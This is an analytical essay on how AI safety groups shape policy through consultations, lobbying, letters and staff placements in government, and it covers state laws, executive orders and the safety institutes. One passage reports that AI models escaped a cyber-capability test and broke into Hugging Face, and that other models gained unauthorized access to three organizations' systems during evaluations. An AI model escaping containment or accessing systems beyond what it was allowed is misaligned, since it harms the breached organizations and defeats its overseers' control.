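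Legislators who sponsor the bills also face attacks. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, he was opposed by Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its spokesperson accused him of supporting policies that would undermine American leadership in AI (Good Morning America, 2026).

#### Defending the state laws

Congress can override state AI laws. In 2025 some Republicans tried to use provisions in a large budget bill, H.R. 1, to stop states from regulating AI. Encode AI (2025) reported spending $50,000 on lobbying that spring, partly on those provisions, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove them. Many governors, state attorneys general and children's groups also opposed the provisions, and with a margin that wide, the vote to remove them would have passed without any one of these opponents. Congress rejected a second attempt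 later that year.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed in June 2026, would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce and give CAISI more money. In return, as Leicht describes in *The Flood*, it would override many state laws on AI. A safety organization could reasonably accept this trade, since a federal law would reach every developer and wouldn't depend on two or three governors. It could also refuse, because Congress might weaken the federal rules later, when the states could no longer fill the gap. More than a dozen advocacy groups took the second view in September, when they asked the Senate to leave states free to go further.

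### Three appeals to Washington in 2026

#### The May letter and the June order

On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to administration officials asking them to screen frontier models for security threats before release. Companies whose models failed would lose access to government contracts. CNA reported that the group wanted the government to check for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, CAISI to develop the mandatory requirements, and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The rules would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

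Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 22 days after the group's letter. The timing suggests the letter may have helped, but the order did not settle the letter's main request. On July 30 the group's president, Brad Carson, was still asking the White House to build on the order by creating a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI, and in September the group was still asking for mandatory standards and audits. It evidently didn't think it had obtained the compulsory review it proposed in May.

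Claude Mythos Preview explains the order better than the letter does. Anthropic had shown earlier in the year that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the White House was already working out how to respond when the letter arrived. CAISI had also recently extended its voluntary testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI. Officials were therefore moving toward more testing before anyone at the White House could have read the letter.

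What the government did next also fits the Mythos explanation. Later in June it moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). This is the type of action we'd expect from officials alarmed by one company's cyber capabilities. If the letter had been guiding them, we'd expect its more distinctive features, like the spending threshold or the loss of contracts. (The revenue threshold would prove less, because California's law has a similar one.)

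Carson's group wasn't the only one asking. In May a conservative coalition that included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, called for an executive order requiring safety tests before release, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Steinhauser signed, and so did Jason Van Beek, who had written the Future of Life Institute's submission on the AI Action Plan. The administration might have listened to Bannon even if it ignored Carson. The May letter may have given officials a ready design for a policy they were already considering, but it probably did little to make them consider it.

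Leicht calls the result "a licensing regime by executive fiat", sometimes harsh and sometimes absent. In a sense this is the closest the United States has come to licensing frontier models. But stopping one launch and allowing the next, with no published test for either, is quite different from issuing the certificate that the Center for AI Safety described to the NTIA in 2023.

#### The July letter on the Hugging Face breach

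In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their cyber capabilities and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 30 a coalition led by Carson and Steinhauser asked the administration for an independent investigation, in which outside auditors would establish how the breach happened and judge whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were good enough. MeriTalk lists Palisade Research, the Future of Life Institute and the research nonprofit FAR.AI among the signatories.

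Anthropic announced the same day that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during evaluations. Despite the timing, the letter can't have prompted the announcement, because Anthropic had found the incidents in a large review that it began after learning about OpenAI's breach.

The government responded over the next few months. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for information about safety incidents and privacy. In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. It ordered a report on AI risks, including the control of models, and told one official to set up ways to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

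The second of these comes close to what the coalition wanted and could make incident disclosure a federal practice. But the breach alone would have led many governments to ask why they had heard about it from the company. The letter was useful because it showed officials which gap to close while they were paying attention. Its effect is hard to separate from the breach's, because the coalition would not have written it without the breach.

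#### The September letter to the Senate

The third appeal went to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked that any federal law let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and no ban on stronger state laws. The coalition was broader than in July, with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signing alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. Bores signed as an individual.

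Thirteen days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning courts cannot enforce it.

The accord resembles the letter on audits, but it does the opposite of what the organizations wanted most because it has the companies regulate themselves. It wasn't a reply to the letter, since it came from the president and the letter was addressed to senators. It could even make the Senate's task harder by letting members say that the companies have already agreed to act. By late October, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 federal AI bills, which POGO was still describing as proposals.

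### How the two methods compare

| | Submission | Direct lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time, often spent adapting existing research | Continuing salaries and fees, such as $74,165 for the Center for AI Policy's three lobbyists in one quarter |
| Speed | About four months from the deadline to the AI Action Plan | Days for a letter, but 19 months from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's signature |
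| Publicity | Usually published in full | Meetings are private, and filings list only topics |
| Legal limits | Almost none on agency rules | Tax law limits how much charities can do |
| Result | Usually advice or guidance, occasionally a binding rule | A law, if it succeeds |
| Attribution | Easiest when there is a draft to compare | Easiest when the group formally sponsored a bill |

The speed of both methods depends on the government's schedule. An organization can write to the president the morning after a disaster, while a consultation might not open for a year. But lobbying on a bill has to continue until the bill passes or fails, which explains why small research groups prefer submissions. The tax limits on lobbying give charities another reason to prefer them. Groups organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, like Americans for Responsible Innovation, can lobby as much as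 they can afford, although their donors can't deduct the gifts.

An organization with three lobbyists also competes with many others for the attention of the same offices. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, though most also worked on other subjects.

Lobbying can be harder to trace than a submission. For SB 53, the sponsors' names and every version of the bill are public. In Washington, *Lobbying Report* (Starr, 2026) covers work on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" in the spring of 2026. It lists bills on evaluating AI risks, reporting AI incidents and securing chips, as well as funding for CAISI, so three of the four demands appear in some form. The lobbyists it lists include two former members of Congress. It does not show what they asked for in any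 meeting, or whether anyone agreed.

#### Using both

Organizations often make the same request in consultation submissions and direct lobbying, and they can reuse a failed proposal when events make it more attractive. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for a test of weapons safeguards for government contractors, which the plan left out. Fourteen months after that submission, the group put a similar condition in its May letter and added cyberattacks, which officials were then worried about.

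Direct lobbying also makes it harder to credit some successes to submissions. Between April and June 2025, Encode lobbied Congress and DARPA about a DARPA program on AI reliability. In July, the AI Action Plan gave DARPA an interpretability program, which the Center for AI Policy and IAPS had supported in their submissions. Reliability and interpretability overlap, so officials could have heard about the need for such research from Encode in person, after the docket had closed. Comparing only the submissions with the plan would miss this possibility.

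In California, the two methods worked in sequence. Lobbying led to both SB 1047 and its veto. The veto led to an expert report with a public consultation. Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, and advocates could then cite experts the governor had chosen.

Submissions may matter more once a law has passed, because a law like the RAISE Act leaves an agency to settle practical questions, such as what an incident report must contain. PYMNTS expects the next stage of AI regulation to go "through committees, consultations and comment periods". An organization that helped pass a law but ignored the consultation on its details would leave those details to the companies.

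### Does safety lobbying help the largest companies?

Critics have long suspected that strict AI rules protect the companies that can afford to follow them. Pigman (2026) reported in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Gage writes that the investors behind Leading the Future similarly believe regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. If regulation does entrench incumbents, AI safety organizations that push for it are helping the companies they hope to restrain.

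The proposals described here mostly don't apply to small companies, for which compliance is a greater burden, as Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC warned in 2023. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the proposal in the May letter would have exempted anyone below both its revenue and its spending thresholds. Compliance costs would affect a start-up only once it had become very large, or earlier if its investors worried about the threshold.

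The companies' own behavior is mixed evidence on whether regulation would shield them from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they had little reason to do if the bill would have protected them. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave the group $50 million. Their donation is weaker evidence because the firm invests in many start-ups as well as in OpenAI, so it would also oppose rules that favored incumbents.

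Anthropic is the difficult case for the reply. It asked for changes to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and funds a political group that wants AI safeguards. But the government tried to stop its launch in June 2026, so if Anthropic was trying to capture the regulator, it had little success. Anthropic could sincerely want the rules and still gain from them, since it had been publishing its own safety policies for years before SB 53 required other developers to do so.

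The amendments support the critics more than the original bills do. Lawmakers cut the independent audits, the release bans and the largest penalties, but kept duties to publish safety policies, which the biggest developers had mostly written already. We would expect this if large companies had enough influence to remove whatever would burden them most. It doesn't follow that safety organizations wanted this outcome, and in September 2026 they were asking the Senate to restore the audits.

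## Comparison with placing staff in government

Respondents and lobbyists both depend on officials to write the text they want. Donors who worry about catastrophic risk have also paid for people to work alongside officials, and governments have hired researchers from AI safety organizations to test models and draft rules. Working in government brings people much closer to a decision than sending a submission does. Most of these staff could only advise, though, and a new government could easily undo some of what they helped to write.

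### How people get in

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the best-known Washington fellowship for AI specialists. It trains fellows and places them for up to two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and committees, or think tanks. In an early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, Horizon reported more than 80 fellows since 2022 and promised another 35 that year. By July, there were over 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Some went to think tanks, so the number who have worked inside government is lower.

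Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the most, $11.8 million. The couple were also the main backers of Open Philanthropy. Another $14 million, nearly half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both largely manage money for donors who can stay anonymous, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

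The grants work out to about $376,000 for each of the 80 fellows. This is a rough estimate, because Horizon also runs other programs and some of the fellows started after 2024, but a fellowship clearly costs far more than a 15-page submission.

TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices of both parties. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Jeremy Yu, a technology consultant who joined the office of Republican Representative Julie Fedorchak, and Katherine Jin, who had worked on AI legislation in New York and joined the office of Democratic Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. TechCongress isn't an AI safety organization, and its fellows bring experience in subjects like broadband and government computing, so the number of fellows it places is a poor measure of the safety movement's reach.

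A fellow in Congress can brief the member, suggest witnesses and draft a bill, but the member decides what to introduce.

Agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. A university or nonprofit lends an employee and keeps paying the salary, and the agency may repay all, some or none of it. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such case. Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Georgetown think tank CSET, held several White House posts in 2021 and 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, but the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's pay every month.

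Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He told the Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". His case is unusually good evidence that one person on secondment can affect policy, although many officials with no link to CSET also wanted to slow China's progress in AI.

Governments also hire researchers directly or invite them onto drafting bodies. In these cases, an AI safety organization has no say in who is chosen, and contributes mainly by having trained or employed a suitable candidate.

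### RAND and Executive Order 14110

Matheny became president of RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, in 2022. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him at the White House, also moved to RAND. Both had recently left government when Biden's staff began writing the 2023 executive order on AI. This relied on the same kind of relationship as staff placement, though it wasn't staff placement in the strict sense.

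Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the press accounts in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Politico had reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order as a scheme for censorship, so he had reason to prefer the account that gave RAND a larger role, but RAND did not deny that it had helped.

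Section 4 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) requires reporting of large training runs and computing clusters. If Politico's account is right, RAND's staff had a more direct effect on compute reporting than any respondent whose submission can be traced. They may not have chosen the threshold of 10^26 operations, though. Neither Cruz's letter nor VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* identifies who did, and White House staff could change or discard any draft they received.

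Cruz also pointed out that the order contains all six recommendations Alstott made in Senate testimony on September 19, 2023. That is a perfect score on preference attainment. But Biden signed the order 41 days after the testimony, by which time RAND had reportedly been sending drafts to the White House. Alstott may have been telling senators what he was already telling the people writing the order. A researcher who knew only about the testimony would give it credit that probably belongs to the drafts.

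Parts of the order have other origins. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND center that studied how to protect model weights, told VentureBeat that his center was not directly involved in the order. He added that companies had already accepted the provisions on securing weights in their voluntary commitments to the White House, months before RAND published its report on the subject.

RAND's people could comment on the order while officials were writing it, whereas the arguments in the NTIA's accountability docket went into a later report that had to accommodate the order.

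### The British and American safety institutes

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like" AI. Two months later the UK government made him chair of what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million to spend. By September he had recruited Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, as research director, and the taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC. Jade Leung, who had helped start GovAI and later worked at OpenAI, joined that autumn.

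The taskforce could decide what to test, whom to hire and which outside groups to work with, but it could not stop a company from releasing a model. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which later tested frontier models before their release.

Ministers had announced the taskforce before they chose Hogarth, so the recruits can't have caused its creation, but they may have changed what it did. The original plan put considerable weight on helping Britain build and adopt AI, and by September the taskforce was working mostly on risks. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had also become more interested in those risks over the same months, and may have picked Hogarth for that reason.

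In April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, one of five appointments announced in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop noted that he had also run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, with a focus on national security risks.

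The previous month, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* had reported that some employees of NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign and feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. The article relied on anonymous sources, who may not have worked at NIST. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied in the same article that Biden's order required the institute to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to do so.

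Kaushik's defense also limits how much credit Christiano can get, because the institute would have had to study those risks whoever held the job. The institute also tested only the models that companies agreed to share, including new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that it examined with its British counterpart before their release in late 2024. Christiano most likely affected how the institute designed its tests, which outsiders can see only in part.

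### The people who wrote the EU's Code

The European Commission named 13 chairs and vice-chairs for the Code of Practice in September 2024. Nine of them led the three groups that dealt with the most serious risks, and Bengio chaired one of those groups. Vice-chair Markus Anderljung came from GovAI, and vice-chair Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank on AI risk. Two more vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had helped build the British institute. Others came from different backgrounds, including Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament known for criticizing the power of technology companies.

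The chairs wrote the text of the Code, which no respondent could do. But the Commission and the member states had to approve it, and each company could refuse to sign it. The chairs also had to deal with participants' comments, so none of them could count on a personal view staying in the text.

The requirement for external evaluation is the most likely example of the chairs' influence, because their first draft already included independent assessment. Even this is uncertain, because the Commission had collected more than 400 submissions before the chairs began writing, and some respondents had asked for outside scrutiny.

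### The argument about donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington (summarized in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, *Fortune*). The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees developing AI rules.

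Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI developers, also had a fellow in his office who had come straight from OpenAI. AI researcher Deborah Raji said a licensing regime "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further", according to a Politico report quoted in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. The timing suggests a link between the fellow and the proposal, but Blumenthal had also chaired the May hearing at which Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency. Nothing public shows that the fellow wrote the proposal, and Congress never passed it.

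Critics mainly charged that a few rich donors were using the fellows to turn Washington's attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and that they were doing so covertly. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes a later Politico article in which an unnamed biosecurity researcher called the donors' reach "an epic infiltration".

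The complaint came from both left and right. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks in this network of promoting an arms race. In July 2024 Cruz opened an inquiry into secondments at four agencies. He argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* that technology companies were using the secondments to hold back competitors. In his letter to RAND, he incorrectly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved that stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

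Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in choosing, training or placing fellows. He acknowledged that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. A donor can affect placements without interviewing candidates by funding a program whose staff already share its concerns. But that is weaker control than the critics described, and fellows take their daily instructions from the host office.

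The charge of secrecy is partly right. Open Philanthropy announced its grants on its website, including $5.5 million to RAND for a training program and a research fund. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates another $10.5 million to October 2023. Horizon published a list of its fellows, which Cruz cited in his letter. But the public couldn't see the work that placed staff did. According to Cruz, agencies don't have to report secondments to the government's personnel office. The records of Buchanan's secondment came out in 2026, about five years after he started, and only because of a freedom of information request.

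Others defended the network by saying that few people had the relevant skills. Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience had probably met them. For example, Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who joined the US institute alongside Christiano, said in the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that he had sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when Open Philanthropy grew out of it, and that he knew many of the people at RAND. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, objected to the idea that donors had fooled anyone. He said defense officials had worked on the risks of AI long before effective altruists arrived in Washington.

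The shortage of staff was real, and people far from effective altruism have complained about it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the federal government had lacked the people and technical capacity to foresee developments in AI. Cruz's figures fit this too. He doubted that agencies could have completed the order's more than 100 tasks with only 150 new AI hires unless they had borrowed staff from outside.

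A shortage of technical staff explains why offices accepted the fellows, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Eric Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid staff at the White House science office while Schmidt was investing heavily in AI companies. An office that needs an engineer but can't afford one will tend to accept one funded by whichever donor is interested. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for more technical staff itself, which would answer the critics better than investigating individual fellows would.

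### Compared with a submission

Government staff can object to a sentence the day a colleague writes it, while someone responding to a consultation has to guess months earlier which sentence will matter. Staff also learn what other departments will refuse, and can offer wording they might accept. Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office in 2025 and worked on the AI Action Plan, told Statecraft, an interview newsletter, that formal titles counted for much less there than he had expected. His account suggests that an adviser without formal authority can still have considerable influence.

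Submissions have the advantage of being public. Anyone can compare ARC's answer to the NTIA with the report that cites it, but nobody outside the White House can compare RAND's drafts with the order. Secrecy also causes political trouble. In December 2023 the leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST about research funding for the new safety institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). One of their concerns was a possible partnership with RAND. No public submission from an AI safety organization has caused comparable trouble for the agency that received it.

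Placement is also more vulnerable to elections. The duty to report training runs ended on Trump's first day in office. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025, and NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees soon afterward, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025). Most of Biden's leading AI officials moved to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*. A submission from 2023 stays in the docket, though it is useful only if a later official looks for it.

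Some of the institutions outlasted the people who built them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI did not give it a leading role, which Daniel Remler, a fellow at CNAS, called "a mystery" (CNAS, 2026). The British institute survived the change of government in 2024. The EU's chairs finished their work in July 2025 and left a Code that didn't depend on them.

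It is unclear whether Christiano was still at CAISI in 2026. Peter Cihon, the named contact for its consultation on AI agents, was there that year. He had written a report on AI standards for GovAI in 2019 and had since worked for the software company GitHub. Fellowships in Congress also continued, because congressional staff aren't replaced when the president changes. But the White House was still losing technical staff. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave.

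What fellows achieve is no easier to measure than what respondents achieve. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found that every fellow who had completed the program had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge advises donors and was recommending Horizon. Its figure, like the Center for AI Policy's count of its own meetings, doesn't measure influence on decisions.

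### When an insider reads the submission

An official who already understands a subject can get more out of a submission. They know which of several hundred documents contains new test results and can explain to colleagues why the results matter. They may also have written the consultation's questions, and so asked for evidence that a general question would have missed. When another department objects to a measure, they can answer that outside experts publicly asked for it.

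CAISI's 2026 consultation on AI agents may have worked this way. Its notice covered misaligned models, which gave AI safety organizations an obvious opportunity to comment, and Cihon helped write the analysis of the responses. There's no evidence that he favored his former colleagues, and a public docket makes favoritism easier to notice. Still, METR could expect a better-informed reader there than at an agency where nobody had worked on frontier models.

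When an organization's staff move into government, it is harder to tell what its submission achieved. ARC told the NTIA in June 2023 that evaluators needed deeper access to models. Ten months later its founder, Paul Christiano, was in charge of the government's tests. If the institute then asked companies for more access, a researcher could find the request in ARC's submission and count it as a success, although Christiano would have held the same view if ARC had never filed anything.

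An insider who agrees with a proposal also makes its adoption more likely without the submission, so a match between the submission and the adopted policy is weaker evidence that the submission had an effect. But adoption may have required both. The official might have lost the argument inside the agency without outside evidence, and even the best evidence might have gone unread without the official. In that case, both the submission and the appointment changed the outcome, and comparing documents could not show how much credit each deserves.
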